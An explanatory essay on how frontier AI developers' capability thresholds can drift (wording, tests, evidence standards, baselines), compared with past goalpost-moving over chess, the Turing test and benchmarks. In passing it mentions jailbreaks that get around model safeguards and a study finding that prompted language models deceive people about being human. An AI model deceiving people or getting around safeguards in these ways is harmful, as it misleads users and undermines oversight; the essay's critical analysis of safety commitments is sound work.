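# Familiarity and the erosion of capability thresholds in AI safety commitments

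## What a capability threshold promises and how it can weaken

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that an AI model might gain, with a promise from its developer to add stronger safeguards or stop work if it does. Companies that build the most advanced models began publishing such thresholds in 2023, for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. Language models were then little more than chat interfaces. Anthropic (2026), announcing a rewrite of its own policy, observes that they now browse the web, run code and act over many steps on their own. An ability that sounded alarming in a policy document can feel ordinary once people use it at work every day. It is an open question whether this familiarity has led companies to loosen their thresholds, and it is only one possible reason for the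 changes they have made.

### What the companies have published

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and later compared the resulting policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

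Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023 and made large revisions in October 2024 and February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18, 2023 and replaced it with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, while publishing a separate document to show how its practices match new laws. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024, and the web page for *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists three more, from February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

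All twelve companies in METR's comparison promise safeguards on the models they deploy, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven promise to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. A procedure for changing the policy is therefore more common than a threshold. The companies openly expect their policies to change. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents, and Google DeepMind expects its own to "evolve substantially". A change of wording does not by itself show that a company broke a promise.

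California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds, and to comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In both cases, the company still writes its own thresholds.

A company could limit training computation or risk instead of capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, discusses these alternatives. A limit on training computation is easy to measure, but small models with dangerous abilities can fall below it. A limit on risk itself comes closest to what matters. Aviation regulators use this kind of limit when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record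 of failures from which to estimate one. Capability thresholds are a compromise. The Forum calls capability "an indirect proxy for risk", and because the proxy is imperfect, a company can have honest reasons for relaxing a threshold, but it can also give those reasons when it is relaxing one for others.

### From wording to consequence

A hypothetical developer sets this threshold: *the model can significantly help a person with no experience of fraud to steal $10 million from a bank.* The developer promises not to release a model that reaches this threshold until strong safeguards work. This is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated capability appears.

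The company cannot check the sentence directly, because it cannot send volunteers to rob banks. Instead, its staff build a mock bank, recruit sixty people, and give thirty of them the model and the other thirty only a search engine. They want to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools already available. They set the alarm level in advance at a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. Three people with the search engine (10 per cent) and twelve with the model (40 per cent) complete the theft. The gap is 30 points, which exceeds the alarm level.

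After an alarm, someone still has to judge whether the model reaches the threshold. The mock bank's clerks may have been too trusting, or the volunteers may have given up too easily, and someone has to decide whether 30 points amounts to "significant" help. A rule-out is the company's finding that the model does not reach the threshold, together with the evidence for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination about risk. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns such decisions to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes much of that version but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

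Suppose the invented company decides that its model has crossed the capability threshold. It must now add filters that block requests for help with fraud, check customers' identities and guard the model weights against theft. The next judgement is whether those measures are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) therefore describes two thresholds, one for the dangerous ability and another for the level of remaining risk at which the developer may go ahead. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds the model back, and under some frameworks it also stops training. For example, under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the required safeguards in place.

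### Where a threshold can weaken

Threshold drift is a change in a threshold's wording, test, standard of evidence or consequence that lets through what it would once have caught. The required safeguard belongs with the consequence, since both concern what happens after a model crosses the line. For the invented threshold, drift might look like this:

| Place | Original | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
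| Wording | The model can significantly help a novice steal $10 million | The model can carry out the whole theft for a novice |
| Test | The alarm goes off at a gap of 20 points | After two models set it off, staff move the alarm to 40 |
| Standard of evidence | The developer must show that the model falls short | The developer acts only on proof that the model succeeds |
| Consequence | No release until the safeguards work | Release, with a published account of the risk |

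Changes in wording are the easiest to spot, because anyone can compare two versions. Changes in tests are harder to follow from outside. When a Google DeepMind model sets off an alert, the company may update the alert level if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical capability. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it could also make the alert a little less sensitive with each new model. The company may also make its alerts more cautious if fast progress has made its safety margin too thin.

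The standard of evidence can weaken without any edit to the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be needlessly strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The burden of proof stayed with the company, which is demanding on paper, but how strong the case must be is now a matter of judgement, which can shift from one model to the next. A newsletter article, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a related complaint that the parts of OpenAI's 2025 text on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

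In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

A threshold can also move without any change in its wording if the baseline changes. Suppose the invented developer already sells an earlier model, with which 25 per cent of volunteers rob the mock bank. The new model adds 30 points to the success rate compared with a search engine, but only 15 compared with the earlier model, which is too little to cross the threshold. A successor that raises the success rate to 55 per cent would again add only 15. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and it can happen whenever a company considers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world in which other models and tools already exist.

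A dated baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic has used the AI of 2023 as a baseline. However, the Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that real threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Google DeepMind mixes the two approaches. It measures a model's contribution to misuse against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, it may consider what rivals' public models can already do.

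### Why a company might change one

People may get used to an ability. They see it every day, nothing terrible follows, and it no longer seems like the thing the policy warned about. A similar habit, known as the AI effect, is to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for when an organisation comes to accept a departure from its safety standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. At the invented developer, staff who have watched three models rob the mock bank might find the fourth unremarkable. This is a hypothesis about real capability thresholds, and a change in a threshold does not by itself confirm it.

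A company should sometimes relax a threshold. Suppose the researchers learn that real banks hold every large transfer until a second employee confirms it by phone, a step their mock bank lacked. The 40 per cent success rate would then be very weak evidence about actual theft, and keeping the threshold would burden honest customers and occupy safety staff who could be doing more useful work. A company may also need to tighten a threshold as it learns more, for instance if the volunteers turn out to be much less persistent than real criminals.

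Competition can weaken a threshold even when a developer still thinks its model is risky, because holding the model back may seem to achieve little if a rival has released a comparable one. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes this argument, saying that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". OpenAI must first confirm that any such adjustment to its requirements does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

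Pressure can also come from customers, investors or governments, even when no rival is close. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it lists an anti-regulatory political climate among the reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind weighs some of its security measures against how much they would hinder innovation.

The companies' own explanations are useful but limited. Besides the political climate, Anthropic says that its capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that no company could easily meet the highest safeguards alone. Its failure to mention familiarity is only weak evidence that familiarity played no part, because someone who has grown used to a danger will usually just think the danger is small. Fair accounts of a single revision can also point in opposite directions. OpenAI's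 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for safeguards, and a day later Fortune described the same document as making riskier releases possible.

### Telling the explanations apart

Dates and documents provide most of the useful evidence about why a company changed a threshold. If it did so because it learned something about the risk, there should be a study, an incident or a corrected argument that outsiders can inspect, and it should predate the revision. A long period without accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because good safeguards, luck or a shortage of attackers could explain it, and the same experience makes people complacent.

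The timing of a revision is also evidence of its cause. A revision made just as a model nears the threshold, shortly before a launch, suggests that the threshold had become burdensome to keep. One that closely follows a rival's release suggests competition. Familiarity should take longer to have an effect, because people must first live with the ability for a while. None of this is conclusive. Companies study a threshold hardest when their models are about to reach it, so honest corrections will also cluster around that time.

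Another test is what a competent outsider would conclude from the original text and the test results. If the outsider says that the model crossed the threshold and the company says that it did not, the company's reading of the threshold has probably drifted, whatever the cause. If the outsider cannot tell either, the wording was vague from the start, and Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity is more convincing.

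Comparing a threshold with others at the same company can also help explain why it changed. New knowledge should tighten some thresholds and loosen others. Competition and commercial pressure should mostly loosen them, especially where compliance is expensive. Familiarity should not affect thresholds for abilities that still seem strange, but it could loosen a threshold that costs almost nothing to keep. That case probably offers the best chance to distinguish familiarity from commercial pressure, because the two otherwise produce similar evidence. They can also occur together, because a rival's release adds to the pressure and makes the ability more familiar.

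Some thresholds have also taken effect, even though it would have been easier for the companies to find that they had fallen just short. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in part of the company's training, after a security incident and early signs that a model named Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model did. Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, according to a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

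A small revision from 2025 shows how these checks work in practice. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, part of the safeguards it required for more capable models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its online log of changes. But the company first put the ASL-3 safeguards into force later that month, so the timing is consistent with Anthropic trimming the standard to what it could meet. Anthropic cited no new finding to support the change. It argued that the biological and chemical danger it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, is likelier to cause that than theft by staff. Six weeks before the revision, though, it had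 added a new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Either the difficulty of meeting the standard or a better understanding of the threat could explain why Anthropic made both changes. Familiarity is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic had not yet begun to apply the standard when it changed it.

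## What happened to chess, the Turing test and benchmarks once machines passed them

For about half a century, people have accused one another of moving the goalposts for AI. According to the complaint, someone names a feat that would prove a machine intelligent, a machine performs it, and the feat stops counting. If so, people might also stop treating a capability as dangerous once machines have it. Chess, the Turing test and a few recent benchmarks are good cases for checking the complaint because people wrote down in advance what success would mean.

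### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They reasoned that because a chess game can continue in more ways than any computer could examine, a strong program would have to pick out the promising moves and ignore the rest, as people do.

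In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis quotes the passage and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979, so not everyone shared Hofstadter's expectation.

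IBM's engineers instead built Deep Blue, a machine that could examine 200 million positions a second. The Washington Examiner calculates that this is 36 billion in the three minutes a player has for an average move. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3.5 to 2.5 over six games in New York. Kasparov won the opening game but lost the second, in which the computer's play shocked even its developers, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*.

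Hofstadter had changed his mind before that second match. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in February 1996, adding that he now realised it did not. The Spokesman-Review, which printed the remark, reported that several cognitive scientists thought people had learned more about chess than about intelligence from the machine's first win. Years later, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He had wanted AI to explain how people think, and a machine that searched billions of positions did nothing to explain how Kasparov sees a chessboard.

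Hofstadter's first remark, from February 1996, is hard to explain by familiarity. Chess programs had been improving for years, and some of his change of mind may have come earlier. But no machine had yet won a match against a world champion, so nobody had grown used to such defeats. Hofstadter seems to have reacted to the method, because he had believed that only general thought could produce play of that quality and then saw a calculating machine produce it.

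Kasparov was at first impressed when Deep Blue gave up a pawn during their 1996 match, which he thought no computer would do. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called the move "wonderful and extremely human". He then learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to determine that it would win the pawn back. Kasparov would have made the same move on instinct, and he wondered whether it was still intelligent when a machine found it by arithmetic.

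After the 1997 match, the Yale computer scientist McDermott (1997) remarked in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* on how many people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. A year earlier, he had wrongly told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

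Ordinary familiarity also played a part, though with simpler machines. van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, pointed out that people lose to arcade games, bridge programs and pocket chess computers thousands of times a day, something "so familiar we no longer notice it". Those players had stopped being surprised without being persuaded by any argument, whereas Hofstadter had a reason that others could examine and dispute. Both kinds of people might react to the next chess computer with the same indifference, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

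### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, noticed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. She called the result an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb the programs that work and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems.

Computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known version of the idea that an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it. Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later corrected the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine can do must not be intelligence. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told Wired in 2002 that each piece of intelligence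 "stops being magical" once researchers figure it out, and people then call it just a computation.

These remarks describe the same behaviour but explain it differently. Brooks attributes it to understanding and Tesler to pride, while McCorduck's paradox is partly about how universities and companies divide up their work. These explanations all differ from growing used to something. The remarks are also observations by people in or close to the field, some of whom felt their work had received too little credit, and they don't measure how opinion changed.

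### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes against a computer with about a billion bits of storage. He also predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion will have altered so much" that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He therefore expected time and exposure to make people more willing to call machines intelligent, which is the opposite of the AI effect.

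In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. At an event in London it had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human, just over the 30 per cent that Turing's prediction implies. Few researchers accepted the result as a pass. The chatbot's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and critics objected that this excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

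The first rigorous pass of the Turing test came from an experiment at the University of California San Diego, released in March 2025 and published in 2026. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with another participant and an AI system for up to five minutes, then judged which of them was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. In some, they gave two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, a "persona" prompt that told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others, the prompt only told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background information.

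With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa reached 56 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38 per cent. Of the two systems included for comparison, the older model GPT-4o scored 21 per cent and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent. In a later replication with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent with the persona and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA dropped to 17 per cent.

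The pass mark in this experiment was higher than Turing's. Jones and Bergen required that interrogators do no better than chance, so a machine had to win about half its games. They announced this before collecting data, and justified it on the grounds that the test is about whether people can tell a machine from a human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have met Turing's figure without any persona. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would nearly have met it too, since it fooled 27 per cent of the interrogators among the online workers. That result is good evidence that Turing's figure is a poor standard for intelligence, and it supports anyone who raised the standard for that reason.

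Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Their idea of how machines talk had come from modern chatbots, so a program that behaved differently seemed more human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of an AI, and that results could change quickly as those ideas change. The difficulty of the Turing test therefore depends on what the public is used to, even if the rules stay the same. However, neither an interrogator's own knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted whether they would guess correctly.

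The experiment also provides rare data on the AI effect. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In San Diego, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, but made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, emotions or humour in 50 per cent. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. Jones and Bergen suggest that computers have become so good at logic and calculation that people now see social skill as the hardest human quality to imitate. This is roughly what Tesler described, but nobody ran the same experiment in 1950, so the comparison relies on Turing's guess about what people would ask.

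Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), observed that a machine passing the Turing test "barely made the news" and argued that visitors from the 1990s would have found current systems humanlike or even frightening. Some people disputed the result, including one contributor to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an online discussion of the study, who did not want to call it a pass until a model had succeeded under further conditions. The researchers accepted that a machine had passed but questioned the test. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that passing the test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

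Familiarity may well explain the silence about the formal Turing test result. By March 2025 hundreds of millions of people had been talking to chatbots for two years, so the result added little to what they already believed. If so, people had stopped noticing the ability, but they also no longer doubted that machines had it.

### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at UC San Diego, argued in Nature that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for real competence in many domains and sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, which the Turing test examines. The next is expert work, such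 as gold-medal performance in mathematics olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third when almost no human meets it.

They apply the same rule to other objections, arguing that a standard for general intelligence cannot disqualify people whom everyone regards as intelligent. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

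A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), replied that the four authors use "general intelligence" and "AGI" as though they meant the same thing. Others object that the comparison treats both humans and models as black boxes, even though engineers designed the models and know their basic operating principle. This second objection resembles the attitude Brooks described, in which knowing how something works counts against its being intelligent. It might still be right, but it would need a further argument for why a system's intelligence should depend on whether we understand it.

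When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance, whereas the leading companies now try to remove it. The researchers Musser interviewed disagree about where it lies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel both worked on AGI before it was fashionable. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data, and Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it works faster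 than he does but lacks a creative spark.

Some people are raising the threshold for general intelligence while others are lowering it. Companies that sell AI or the chips for it gain from declaring early that machines have reached it, and OpenAI has done so. Familiarity alone would not predict this, because people at these companies have the most exposure to the models and are also the most willing to call them generally intelligent.

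The term "AGI" once had legal consequences as well. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and some of Microsoft's rights under its agreements with OpenAI, in which it began investing in 2019, depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, traces how those agreements changed. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and could also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. On April 27, 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates. The payments now run until 2030 and the licence for models and products until 2032, whether or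 not OpenAI reaches AGI.

A little over four months after that, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without contractual consequences. Reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract episode is the closest parallel in the history of AI to a capability threshold with consequences. Two companies with opposed interests wrote a vague capability into a contract, appointed judges to interpret it, and abandoned it six months later, before the judges had decided anything. They changed it openly, by agreement, and probably for commercial reasons. A developer that writes its own safety threshold needs no counterparty's consent to change it.

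### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of problems for comparing AI models. Most soon approach saturation, the point at which models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and researchers then write harder ones. The ARC-AGI series, which the nonprofit ARC Prize runs, shows how quickly this now happens.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of coloured-grid puzzles whose rule the solver must work out from a few examples. The designers look for problems that are easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, states that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no training. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize announced version 2 on March 24, 2025 and version 3 on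 March 25, 2026.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, François Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported that o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, scored 3 per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited each team's computation, reached 24 per cent, as ARC Prize reported that December. Version 2 was close to saturation by the time version 3 came out. Models seemed to be back at the start with version 3's new games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, relays scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

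| Date | Entrant | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | not yet released |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | not yet released |
| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2, 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months. On the original ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all score 98.5 per cent. Smaller and cheaper models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3, with several below 10 per cent, so it still separates them from the leading models.

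The jump in September partly reflects a change in test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 had scored in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a gain of about 55 percentage points. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up, so the benchmark is not yet saturated under those conditions.

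ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had a better reason than most for this, because it had warned when it launched version 3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its staff had wrongly expected that machines would go on needing many more moves than people to work out a new game. In the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported this prominently and called it a milestone. For the next versions, it is considering testing open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

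FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, followed a similar course. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares that score with weaker results on practical work, such as 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office processes. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

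A benchmark series that always selects tasks machines find hard will make the newest models look weak at first. This is a sensible way to direct research, and releasing a new version does not in itself move the goalposts, but it can mislead readers who look only at the latest scores. In spring 2026, the same generation of models could nearly saturate ARC-AGI-2 but made little progress on ARC-AGI-3. A headline about only the ARC-AGI-3 results would have given a poor idea of what the models could do.

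### Moved goalposts or poor proxies

The best reply to the charge of moving the goalposts is that the old tests were poor proxies, which became clear when machines passed them. People proposed chess as a test of thought because they assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play well. If a machine without general intelligence can play well, that assumption was false, and it would be stubborn to keep treating chess as proof. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on the dispute, calls such abilities "false summits", after the ridges that climbers mistake for the top of a mountain, and describes the usual accusation as "too quick".

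A little arithmetic shows why honest correction and goalpost-moving look the same from outside. Suppose that someone in 1990 gives a certain machine a 10 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. This person thinks that an intelligent machine would certainly beat the world champion, and that an unintelligent one would do so only one time in a hundred. The machine wins. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is intelligent rises to

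0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92 per cent.

Then the person learns that the machine works by examining 200 million positions a second, and that any machine with this design would win, intelligent or not. The person had given an unintelligent machine a one in a hundred chance of winning. That chance is now a certainty, so the estimate that the machine is intelligent drops back to 10 per cent. The person reasoned correctly throughout and was wrong only about the original one in a hundred, but an onlooker sees a sceptic who promised to be impressed by a win and then was not.

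But a person who simply dislikes the conclusion can use the same reasoning, saying after every success that an unintelligent machine would have succeeded too. The reply is convincing only with evidence from outside the test. For chess that evidence was strong. Deep Blue could only play chess, and for years afterwards programs that excelled at one game were useless at everything else. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had noted in 1988 that it is easier to make computers play checkers at an adult level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Brooks later joked that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. The proxy they chose turned out to be relatively easy for a machine.

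There is also a fairly good case that the Turing test was a poor proxy for intelligence. Critics had argued long before any machine passed it that human judges are too easily fooled, and ELIZA's scores support them. So does the finding that instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its success rate without any change to the underlying model. But the test can still be an excellent measure of deception. Jones and Bergen stress that the models can now deceive people about whether they are human. That ability is useful for fraud, so the result has practical consequences even if it does not prove intelligence.

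The reply is weakest when people add a requirement only after a machine succeeds and would not apply it to humans. Chen and his co-authors are persuasive on this point. Someone who used to ask for competent conversation and now asks for revolutionary discoveries has not found a flaw in the old test. It is also suspicious that people discover flaws so much more often just after a machine passes than before. Part of the explanation is innocent, because a pass draws attention to a test and reveals how a machine can beat it. That is a reason to give more credit to people who write down a test's limits before anyone passes it, as the staff of ARC Prize do.

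On balance, the poor-proxy reply explains the reaction to chess better than bias does, and it also explains much of the reaction to the Turing test and to benchmarks. Familiarity played a smaller part in this history than the phrase "AI effect" might suggest. It shows most clearly in the lack of surprise among van Gelder's losers and in the quiet reception of the 2025 result.

### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

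A dangerous capability matters because of what people can do with it, whereas a win at chess mattered as evidence about the machine's mind. The invented developer discussed earlier has a threshold that concerns a novice stealing $10 million from a bank. If the model helps the thief by blindly searching through thousands of scripts, without understanding them, the bank still loses its money. "It is only calculation" was a serious point about Deep Blue's mind, but it is irrelevant to a theft, and a company that relaxed a danger threshold on those grounds would be making a clear mistake.

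The objection that a test was a poor proxy can also apply to the safety tests, though. The mock bank stands in for real theft much as chess stood in for thought, and if it lacks a security check that a real bank would have, that is a fair reason to discount the volunteers' success. As before, an outsider can judge such a claim by asking for evidence from outside the test and, preferably, a list of the test's limits that the developer wrote before the model passed.

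How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. In the chess example, the sceptic ended with a 10 per cent chance that the machine was intelligent, so it was reasonable not to call it intelligent. But a 10 per cent chance that a model can help a novice cause a catastrophe is a very good reason not to release it without safeguards. The same doubts about a test can therefore justify not calling a machine intelligent without justifying lifting a restriction. Hofstadter risked only embarrassment if he was wrong about Deep Blue, whereas a developer who wrongly dismisses a warning sign may expose other people to harm.

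When models saturate an intelligence benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and little depends on how long that takes. A danger test, however, is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only while the model fails it. Even an easy test can provide this evidence, because a model that cannot rob a poorly secured mock bank is unlikely to rob a real one. Once models pass, the developer loses that evidence and may have nothing to replace it, as has happened with some tests of research ability and with simulated computer networks for testing hacking. The developer can then treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a better test exists, or it can call the old test uninformative and carry on as before, which has the same effect as weakening the threshold.

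Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one better suited to the model. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging danger, because criminals will use whatever tools make the model work best. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities only under standard conditions could honestly report a score far below what its model can achieve.

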